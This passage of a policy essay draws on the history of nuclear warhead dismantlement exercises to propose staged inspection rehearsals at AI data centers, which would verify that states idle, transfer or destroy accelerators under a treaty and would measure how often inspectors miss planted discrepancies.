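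Comparing photographs worked very well, but the searches and the many seals took a lot of time. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. Torland had covered some tools to hide their design. The inspectors couldn't seal these tools because Torland needed them for the work, even though a cover could have concealed a shielded container. Torland also had too few staff, so the inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

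The inspectors nonetheless reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. One reason they gave was Torland's "exemplary" cooperation, but this is weak evidence because a cheating host would also have a strong incentive to appear cooperative. Unlike FT-34, the exercise had no fakes for the inspectors to find, so nobody could compare their confidence with their accuracy. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledged that nothing the inspectors did could prove the object was an Odin bomb, and left the initialization problem unsolved.

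In December 2010 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection with a less cooperative host. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012) describes three days at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Britain now playing the host country, Torland. The planners told Torland's team to put security first and to respond to requests rather than anticipate them. The team refused to provide maps, allow GPS readings or describe how the weapon's container was built. Citing safety rules, it let in four inspectors at a time for 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this limit applied to the room with the container, but Torland meant the whole building, so they spent much of their time changing into protective clothing.

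Torland also supplied and operated all the equipment. To make up for this, the inspectors chose two sets of seals at random from Torland's supply. They took one set away to test to destruction, and Torland carried the other into the facility in a clear plastic bag so that both sides could watch it. But both sides lost sight of the bag at times before Torland's staff applied the seals, and a dishonest host could have swapped the seals then.

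The inspectors met the objectives of their visit, but they had little confidence in the results and couldn't identify the routes by which Torland might have diverted material. The two exercises suggest that inspectors' confidence depends heavily on how the host behaves, so they could trust an honest but secretive host less than a helpful one that is cheating.

The US and Britain, both nuclear-armed, held a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011. According to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), the two countries played fictional states that had to negotiate which instruments to use, and then the procedure for using them, before the inspectors could visit.

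### Exercises with more countries

The Quad, a partnership of the US, Britain, Norway and Sweden, held an exercise named LETTERPRESS in 2017. It took place at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). Smartt's planning paper, *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, describes the aim as a realistic, repeatable exercise using stand-ins that would not reveal weapon designs.

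The players tried out ways to check whether the host had declared everything on the site, which is a different task from tracking a declared warhead, according to Sweden Abroad (2018). *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection body succeeded in the role-play, and that countries with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. That supports including other countries in inspections, but it doesn't establish how often such a body would miss a hidden warhead. The Quad later divided its work into separate programs on verification strategies and technologies, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

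France and Germany organized the NuDiVe exercises in 2019 and 2022. In 2022 the host's team carried out the simulated dismantlement and the inspection procedures, because security rules kept the inspectors from doing the work themselves. According to Universität Hamburg, the inspectors told the host's staff what they wanted done and tried to collect enough evidence to rule out any diversion of nuclear material.

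This arrangement protects the host's secrets, but inspectors who can't touch an instrument have to trust both the instrument and the person using it. Some of the equipment in NuDiVe came from outside the two organizing countries. Duckworth, Akiyama and colleagues list the Japanese Atomic Energy Agency and Sandia National Laboratories in the US among the organizations that provided and operated it. The US and China could likewise get some of their instruments from a third country, though each would still want to take apart a sample of them.

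### Confirming that nothing is there

Inspectors can avoid much of the secrecy problem if they only have to confirm that a site has no warheads. The host can let them look closely at an ordinary crate, because nothing inside it would reveal a weapon's design.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners rehearsed an inspection on March 8, 2023, at a former air-defense site near Menzingen in Switzerland. In the scenario, states had agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at bases with missiles or aircraft that could deliver them. The inspectors had satellite images, a diagram of the site and two kinds of radiation measurement to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

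The host's diagram separated buildings that could store nuclear weapons from auxiliary ones that could not, such as offices and small structures. The inspectors found buildings missing from the diagram and challenged the classification of several others, according to Open Nuclear Network (2023). In two cases they took measurements and photographs for their report. They checked the diagram before choosing two places to inspect more closely. If they had chosen from the original diagram, the host could have kept a building from being chosen by leaving it off or calling it an office.

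Podvig concludes that the experiment showed that the approach is viable. He accepts that it is easier to reverse than dismantlement, because the weapons still exist elsewhere and the host could bring them back. A host could likewise return stored accelerators to an empty data hall.

### What carries over to accelerators

The initialization problem is much smaller for accelerators. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff thought that only an explosion could prove a warhead was real, but inspectors can test an accelerator's performance in minutes and then destroy it. A fake that passed the test without outside help would need about as much computing power as a real accelerator, so the host would gain little by handing it over.

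Inspectors can also get a trustworthy template by buying several H100s from different resellers, then weighing, X-raying and testing them to learn what a genuine one looks like. The host couldn't know in advance which boards they would buy. Inspectors can't do this with chips that a company makes only for its own data centers, but they could choose reference boards at random from servers they had seen doing real work, much as they might take a reference warhead from a missile on duty.

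Destroying an accelerator should also expose far fewer secrets than destroying a warhead, since foreign laboratories can already buy a commercial model and take it apart. FT-34's empty containers are still a useful warning, because the layout of cables and cooling equipment in a data hall could reveal how a company trains its models. The UK-Norway Initiative also found that individually harmless answers can become sensitive in combination. It suggested that hosts agree to requests only in principle until they have seen all of them.

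FT-34's inspectors noticed only 56 percent of the secrets exposed to them, which gave the host some accidental protection. AI could remove that protection by finding patterns in photographs and notes that people would miss. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on monitoring AI computing, warns that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations but also infer things they were never meant to learn. A host that understood this might allow less access than it would have in 1967.

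A separate building, like the one recommended after FT-34, would keep inspectors away from the secrets in the data hall. But moving the boards there would add a handover, and the 2010 exercise showed how easily both sides can lose track of a small bag of seals. Drilling the chips before the move would make such a lapse matter much less, whereas even a badly damaged warhead still contains valuable plutonium.

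Some nuclear inspection techniques have no equivalent for accelerators. Inspectors can search a room for plutonium with a radiation detector, but an accelerator that is switched off emits nothing that would distinguish it from other electronics, so they would have to open cupboards and X-ray boxes. At Menzingen, inspectors could classify small structures as auxiliary because a warhead wouldn't fit inside, but a small storeroom could hold hundreds of accelerators. Running them there would require far more power and cooling than a storeroom usually has.

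Inspectors would also have to check far more accelerators than warheads. FT-34's inspectors spent an average of 25 minutes on each weapon. At that pace, ten teams working around the clock would need almost six months to examine 100,000 accelerators. Practice would help, since one group cut its average from 26 minutes to 16 between its first and second batches of weapons. Sampling would help much more, and it suits accelerators better than warheads because one missing accelerator matters far less than one missing warhead, which could destroy a city. A single H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

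Small error rates matter more at this scale, however. If inspectors rejected 5 percent of genuine accelerators, as FT-34's inspectors did with real weapons even when they had X-rays, an honest host with 100,000 boards would face 5,000 false accusations. If weighing were off by 3 percent, a host could hide 3,000 boards, enough to finish a prohibited run in about ten days. Inspectors should do better with one type of board and one set of scales than FT-34's did with several types of weapon at four plants, but they would need to measure their error rates before relying on them.

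Inspectors checking accelerators that are still in use would face the main problem of warhead inspections, because the computation they need to check is secret. Cankaya's isolated computers, which rerun a sample of the work and release little more than a pass or a fail, would serve as an information barrier. Their task would be more difficult than that of the British and Norwegian device, which only had to recognize one radioactive material. Both sides would have to trust a system that handles many AI models and must be updated whenever the software changes, and the host could not let inspectors take away any part that had stored the host's data.

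## Rehearsing the inspections at a working data center

The 1967 American exercise with fake warheads produced an error rate for each level of access. Nobody has published anything similar for accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable" because it needs no new technology, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware. The framework's creators don't yet consider that level feasible. Nobody knows how often inspectors would overlook a missing board or a running server, but a rehearsal could measure this.

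### What engineers and researchers have tried

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly rehearsed inspecting a data center shutdown or the transfer or destruction of accelerators, though a government or company may have done so in private. The public work mostly concerns accelerators that keep running.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest thing to a rehearsal. Lucid will fit monitoring devices to two servers, containing 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute that will keep using its cluster for ordinary work. The devices should show where the accelerators are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team, whose job is to defeat the system, will then try to fake the power readings, forge the chips' signed reports and tamper with the hardware. Lucid won't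 see the attack plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

Lucid aims to detect unauthorized changes in an accelerator's location, which would be directly useful for checking transfers. It also aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. That margin of error would be too wide on its own for a large working site, since 10 percent of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The project is due to last 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem.

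Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California. They could practice fitting seals or tracing cables there, but Lucid doesn't guarantee that the cabinet will contain any accelerators.

Amodo's pilot rack of H200s tests a different part of the problem, which is whether inspectors can record a data center's traffic and rerun a sample of its work. Amodo also publishes a review of progress across the field. According to Lucid Computing's summary, Amodo grades physical security and audits as "not on track" and reports that nobody has begun red-teaming recomputation.

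Researchers have also held several meetings, but the published accounts don't mention anyone playing a host with something to hide. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a minimal system to build. In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals and students spent two days studying records of past inspections, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed sensors, cryptographic proofs and recomputation at a workshop near a computer security conference. According to its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the methods were not ready to use at scale.

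This isn't surprising, because the field is small. Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on the problem full time, and that less than £15 million in total had been spent on the technology for international agreements. Milton runs Amodo and acknowledges an interest in that number growing.

Several groups have proposed more ambitious projects. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to host joint experiments with companies and other governments, including international ones in 2027. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests a competition in which each team gets a cluster using less than a megawatt of power and signs mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The think tank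 also recommends a pilot data center designed for verification from the start. These projects would mainly test tools for monitoring computation, but the same clusters could host drills with seals, crates and shredders.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Amodo and Milton both cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. It grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it by 1987 because they couldn't agree on how to check the size of an explosion.

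Seismometers in other countries could estimate the yield of an underground nuclear test from the shaking of the ground. *Test ban compliance* describes the argument over whether such estimates were accurate enough. The Reagan administration thought they weren't, and preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable got shorter. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that a larger explosion produces a shock wave that starts out faster. CORRTEX was more intrusive than using seismometers abroad because foreign technicians had to work close to a nuclear device.

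The two governments decided to try the methods on real explosions, one at each country's test site. They announced the plan in December 1987 and signed a detailed agreement in May 1988. By that summer the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, and six Soviet scientists had already been in Nevada for three earlier American tests. The joint tests took place in Nevada on August 17 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. Both countries measured both explosions. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) says they would use techniques proposed by each side.

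After the second test, the White House said the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators went back to Geneva and wrote new rules. A protocol signed in June 1990 let each country take measurements like these at the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty that year, and it took effect in December. The Soviet Union had already held its last nuclear test by then, so American scientists never used the new procedure there.

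The experiment did less to settle which method was more accurate. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic records, using calibration curves that predated the test. This was close to the on-site measurements, so the seismic method, which the administration distrusted, had worked well at least once. The trial gave both governments a clear idea of what accepting the other's equipment would involve. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

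In a similar exchange for accelerators, American inspectors could visit a Chinese data center and Chinese inspectors could visit an American one, using the same rules and instruments. Neither side tried to deceive the other in 1988, but the organizers of this exchange would have to stage some cheating to find out how often inspectors miss it, as the Americans did with fake warheads in 1967. They would also have to move faster, because the 1988 experiment took nine months from its announcement to the second explosion, about as long as the world's stock of AI computing power takes to double.

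### Choosing a site and writing the scenario

The exercise below is a construction from these precedents and not an existing plan. Its staffing, times and costs are illustrative.

Suppose the host lends a data hall with 1,024 accelerators in 128 servers. 120 of the servers hold 960 H100s, and the other eight hold 64 older A100s that the host was about to scrap. At full load the hall uses about a megawatt. The H100s alone would cost about $24 million at their original price, so borrowing a working hall for a week or two is far cheaper than building one.

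Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers separate from other kinds of computing and from sensitive military facilities. Other computers in the building would make the power readings harder to interpret, and a military host would have more secrets to protect. A first rehearsal should follow the same advice. A university or national research cluster would be a good site, and Milton suggests Isambard, a British supercomputer, as a possible testbed.

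The written scenario would name two fictional states and give the exact terms of their agreement. The host state would have to switch off 88 servers, move 32 to another site where they may only run existing models, and destroy the eight old ones. These three groups would include all 1,024 accelerators.

The organizers also need to decide whom the inspectors represent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties and found that states inspected each other in 95 percent of the two-country cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body about 47 percent of the time. A rehearsal for a US-China agreement should therefore probably use the two countries' own officials, even if a third country helps run it.

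A third group, the evaluators, would plant the discrepancies and keep the list of them secret. They should belong to neither side and, like the red team at Lucid's testbed, should choose their tricks without showing them to whoever designed the inspection. For safety, the site manager would have to know that the evaluators might interfere with equipment, but the technicians who work with the inspectors shouldn't know where.

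### The declaration and the ground rules

A week before the inspectors arrive, the host gives them a declaration listing each accelerator's model, serial number and rack position, and whether it works. The evaluators should first check this list against the hardware themselves, because a working data center's records contain mistakes. One or two serial numbers may be wrong even before anyone plants discrepancies for the exercise. Otherwise, the evaluators might score an inspector who found such a mistake as having raised a false alarm.

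The ground rules set where inspectors may go, which instruments they may bring and who takes the photographs. They should also specify which area a time limit covers, when the clock starts, and whether it stops while people change clothes or wait for an escort, because Britain and Norway were confused over the 75-minute limit in 2010.

They should also cover real problems that could arise during the exercise. Either side should be able to halt it if there is a fire alarm, an injury or a risk to a customer's data. If inspectors find a real security hole in the building, they should tell the host privately and give it time to fix it. Both sides should agree before the start on what they will publish, including the failures, because a host that has just done badly will be less willing to agree afterward.

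The host can protect most of its digital secrets by removing the storage drives and wiping the memory before inspectors touch a server. The inspectors' performance test can then run from a drive that both sides have examined.

### Running the drills

The table gives the number of people on duty at any one time. "Seeds" are discrepancies that the evaluators have planted.

| Stage | Inspectors | Host staff | Evaluators | Hours | Person-hours | Seeds |
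|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' count and preparation | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 128 | – |
| Baseline | 10 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 352 | 6 |
| Idling drill | 4 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 240 | 5 |
| Transfer drill | 6 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 204 | 5 |
| Destruction drill | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 96 | 4 |
| Joint review | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 176 | – |
| Total | | | | 84 | 1,196 | 20 |

**Baseline.** The inspectors work in pairs. Two pairs run the performance test on 12 servers at a time. If each round lasts half an hour, testing all 128 takes about five and a half hours. The other three pairs read every serial number, at a minute each, and fingerprint the 320 boards that will be moved or destroyed, at five minutes each. This would take one pair about 44 hours, so it takes three pairs about 15.

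The evaluators have planted two wrong serial numbers, two dead boards that the declaration lists as working, and an older board labeled as an H100. They have also hidden a 129th server in a storeroom. The wrong numbers and dead boards represent honest mistakes, so the inspectors should report them without accusing anybody. The hidden server tests whether the inspectors look beyond the racks on the list.

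**Idling.** Data centers sometimes shut down part of a hall to maintain electrical equipment, and the drill can use one of these shutdowns. The host opens the breakers for the 88 servers, and the inspectors seal the handles, install their own power and heat sensors and keep watch for 24 hours. Electricians will need to break some of the seals to do their work, so inspectors also get practice recording who broke each one and why, then replacing it.

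During the night, the evaluators start two servers in rows that are supposed to be off. One runs on a battery, so the panel meters still read zero and the server can be detected only by its heat. The other draws power through a cable from a rack that is allowed to stay on. The evaluators also close two breakers and reseal them with counterfeit seals, and make one power meter read too low, as a faulty meter might.

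How soon the inspectors notice a restart matters as much as whether they notice it. A large site could finish a prohibited run within hours of restarting, so an alarm the next morning should count as a miss. The scenario might give inspectors an hour to detect the restart.

When the drill ends, the evaluators should time the restart. The host has to turn the servers back on anyway, and negotiators would have a measured restart time instead of a guess. The evaluators should record how long the first server and the whole hall take to restart, and how many boards fail when the power comes back.

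**Transfer.** The host already plans to move 32 servers to another of its buildings. The inspectors check the servers' 256 accelerators against their fingerprints, seal the crates, ride with the truck and check everything again on arrival. To test the inspectors, the evaluators swap two boards before the crates close, replace a crate's seal on the road and have the driver make an unexplained 40-minute stop. Nobody tampers with the load during the stop, but the inspectors should still report it and recheck the load.

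Once the servers are running again, the evaluators start a small training job on one of them. Whether the inspectors can detect it depends on which tools are available. They could test Amodo's or Lucid's equipment here or, if neither is ready, at least compare the host's job records with their own power readings.

**Destruction.** The eight old servers contain only 64 boards, which a shredding line would destroy in 21 minutes at one board every 20 seconds. That is too short to find out whether inspectors become tired and careless. The host could add 1,376 scrap circuit boards from other equipment, making 1,440 in total, enough for a full eight-hour shift.

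The evaluators put two replicas among the A100s, swap a tested board for scrap on its way to the shredder, and remove another during a staged jam. At the end they return the two real boards for the host to shred, so that the final certificate is true. The register should then show 960 accelerators, with 704 in the original hall and 256 at the new site.

At $100 an hour, staff time would cost about $120,000. If the idling drill kept 704 H100s off for eight hours longer than the maintenance required, and each could earn $3 an hour, the host would lose another $17,000. Travel, instruments and the shredder would add to this. An organizer should also pay for the retired A100s if the host could have sold them.

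### What the results would prove

Even if the inspectors find all 20 seeded discrepancies, their true miss rate could be well above zero. If they miss a fraction m of discrepancies on average, their chance of finding all n in an exercise is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 14 percent, they would find all 20 about 5 percent of the time, so the organizers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 14 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 5 percent, inspectors would have to find 59 out of 59.

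| Seeds | Missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 20 | 2 | 28% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |

Three exercises with 20 seeds each would provide 60, just enough if the inspectors missed none.

These figures assume that every seed is equally hard to find, but a wrong serial number is much easier to find than a server running on a battery. If the inspectors catch both live servers, this shows only that their miss rate for live servers is probably below 78 percent. A good score on paperwork shouldn't reassure anyone about the power checks, so the organizers should publish results for each type of seed and repeat the important tests many times. For idling, they can do this easily by starting a server on 59 separate occasions during a long maintenance period and checking whether an alarm follows each time.

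How much a miss rate matters depends on the type of check. When sampling boards at random, inspectors who overlook 14 percent of the fakes they test can compensate by testing about 347 boards instead of 298 to detect a 1 percent substitution. But this works only if the misses are random. If one type of fake always passes, testing more boards won't help, and a cheating host that discovered this would use only that type. The evaluators should therefore investigate every miss to find out whether the inspector was careless or the method can't detect that type of fake at all.

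The inspectors shouldn't know how many seeds there are. If they knew there were 20, they would search hard until they had found 20 and then relax. Some exercises should have no seeds, to see whether inspectors who expect cheating start to imagine it.

**False alarms.** The hall has about 1,000 accelerators that inspectors should pass, so the organizers can measure how often inspectors wrongly report one. Even if they report none, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300 false reports at a site with 100,000 accelerators. The evaluators should also record what happens after each false report, because one that both sides resolve in ten minutes with an X-ray does much less harm than one that stops work for a day.

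Evaluators should time each task separately, including any waiting. If a baseline check that was supposed to take a minute takes three, inspecting a large site will need three times as many people. Evaluators should also record how long the host's accelerators were unavailable, since companies will care more about this downtime than about the inspectors' wages.

**Leaks.** The host could plant ten harmless fake secrets, such as an invented project name on a whiteboard or an unusual pattern of network cables. Afterward, the evaluators would ask the inspectors what they had noticed, then give their notes and photographs to analysts with good AI tools, who might find things that no inspector had seen. If the analysts recovered none of the ten, the true recovery rate could still be up to 26 percent, and a real secret might be easier or harder to recover than an invented one. Still, the count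 would give a company's security staff a rough estimate of the risk to discuss, rather than only a general fear of visitors.

### Secrets, staged sites and helpful hosts

Some companies will refuse even with these protections, and their concerns are reasonable. An inspector who has spent two weeks in a data hall learns about its layout, staff and locks, and will remember them after the drives are wiped. Inspections could begin at sites that have little to hide, or a government could test its own sites first. Milton points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away confidential information.

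*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters, perhaps limited to checking a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Such a visit would expose far less than the full exercise, but it wouldn't test whether inspectors can find an undeclared server in a storeroom. It makes more sense as a first visit to a reluctant host than as a replacement for the full exercise.

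A staged site may make the inspection look easier than it is. The host will probably offer a tidy hall with one type of server and good records, while real inspectors will find mixed equipment, old cabling and missing paperwork. The organizers could ask the host for a list of ten halls and choose one at random a few days in advance. A random choice would be harder to fit around a planned maintenance shutdown, so it might suit a second or third exercise better than the first.

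The inspectors can be unrepresentative too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the engineers who designed the checks also carry them out in the rehearsal, the rehearsal may be a poor test of what an ordinary inspectorate could do. At least one team should consist of people whom a treaty body could afford to hire, with only the training they would get in the job.

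The most difficult problem with rehearsals is that the hosts cooperate. A host that volunteers for an exercise wants it to go well, and even one that plays a difficult state, like the fictional one in the 2010 British-Norwegian rehearsal, is following instructions. A government that was cheating could spend years preparing, bribe an inspector or have its chipmaker produce convincing fakes. The Institute for Progress's prizes would help, because a team that earns money for each undetected violation has a reason to invent tricks that the evaluators haven't thought of. But a few engineers are still much less capable than an intelligence service. If they succeed, the inspection has a serious weakness, but an inspection that catches them might still not stop a government.

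That is a reason to bring in government red teams for later exercises, which Milton and the Institute for Progress both recommend. Those teams may not want to publish their best methods, so the parties could agree to publish only how many attempts succeeded and against which type of check.

The nuclear precedent suggests that it would be risky for governments to wait until an agreement looks likely before rehearsing inspections. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, about 13 years after the agency began work. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. A rehearsal could set a modest precedent, because the host's lawyers, security staff and technicians would already have worked out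 how to let inspectors in.

A reciprocal exercise also needs people on both sides who know the subject. Cankaya reported after the Berkeley workshop that mainland China had almost no researchers working on verification for AI treaties. Shih and colleagues have since published their joint Chinese and Western study, but a study is much easier to arrange than a visit to a data hall. The Institute for Progress suggests that the two governments use their new AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether their own inspectors or a third party's would use them. The governments could try the seals and sensors on an empty rack in a third country before either opened a working data center to the other.
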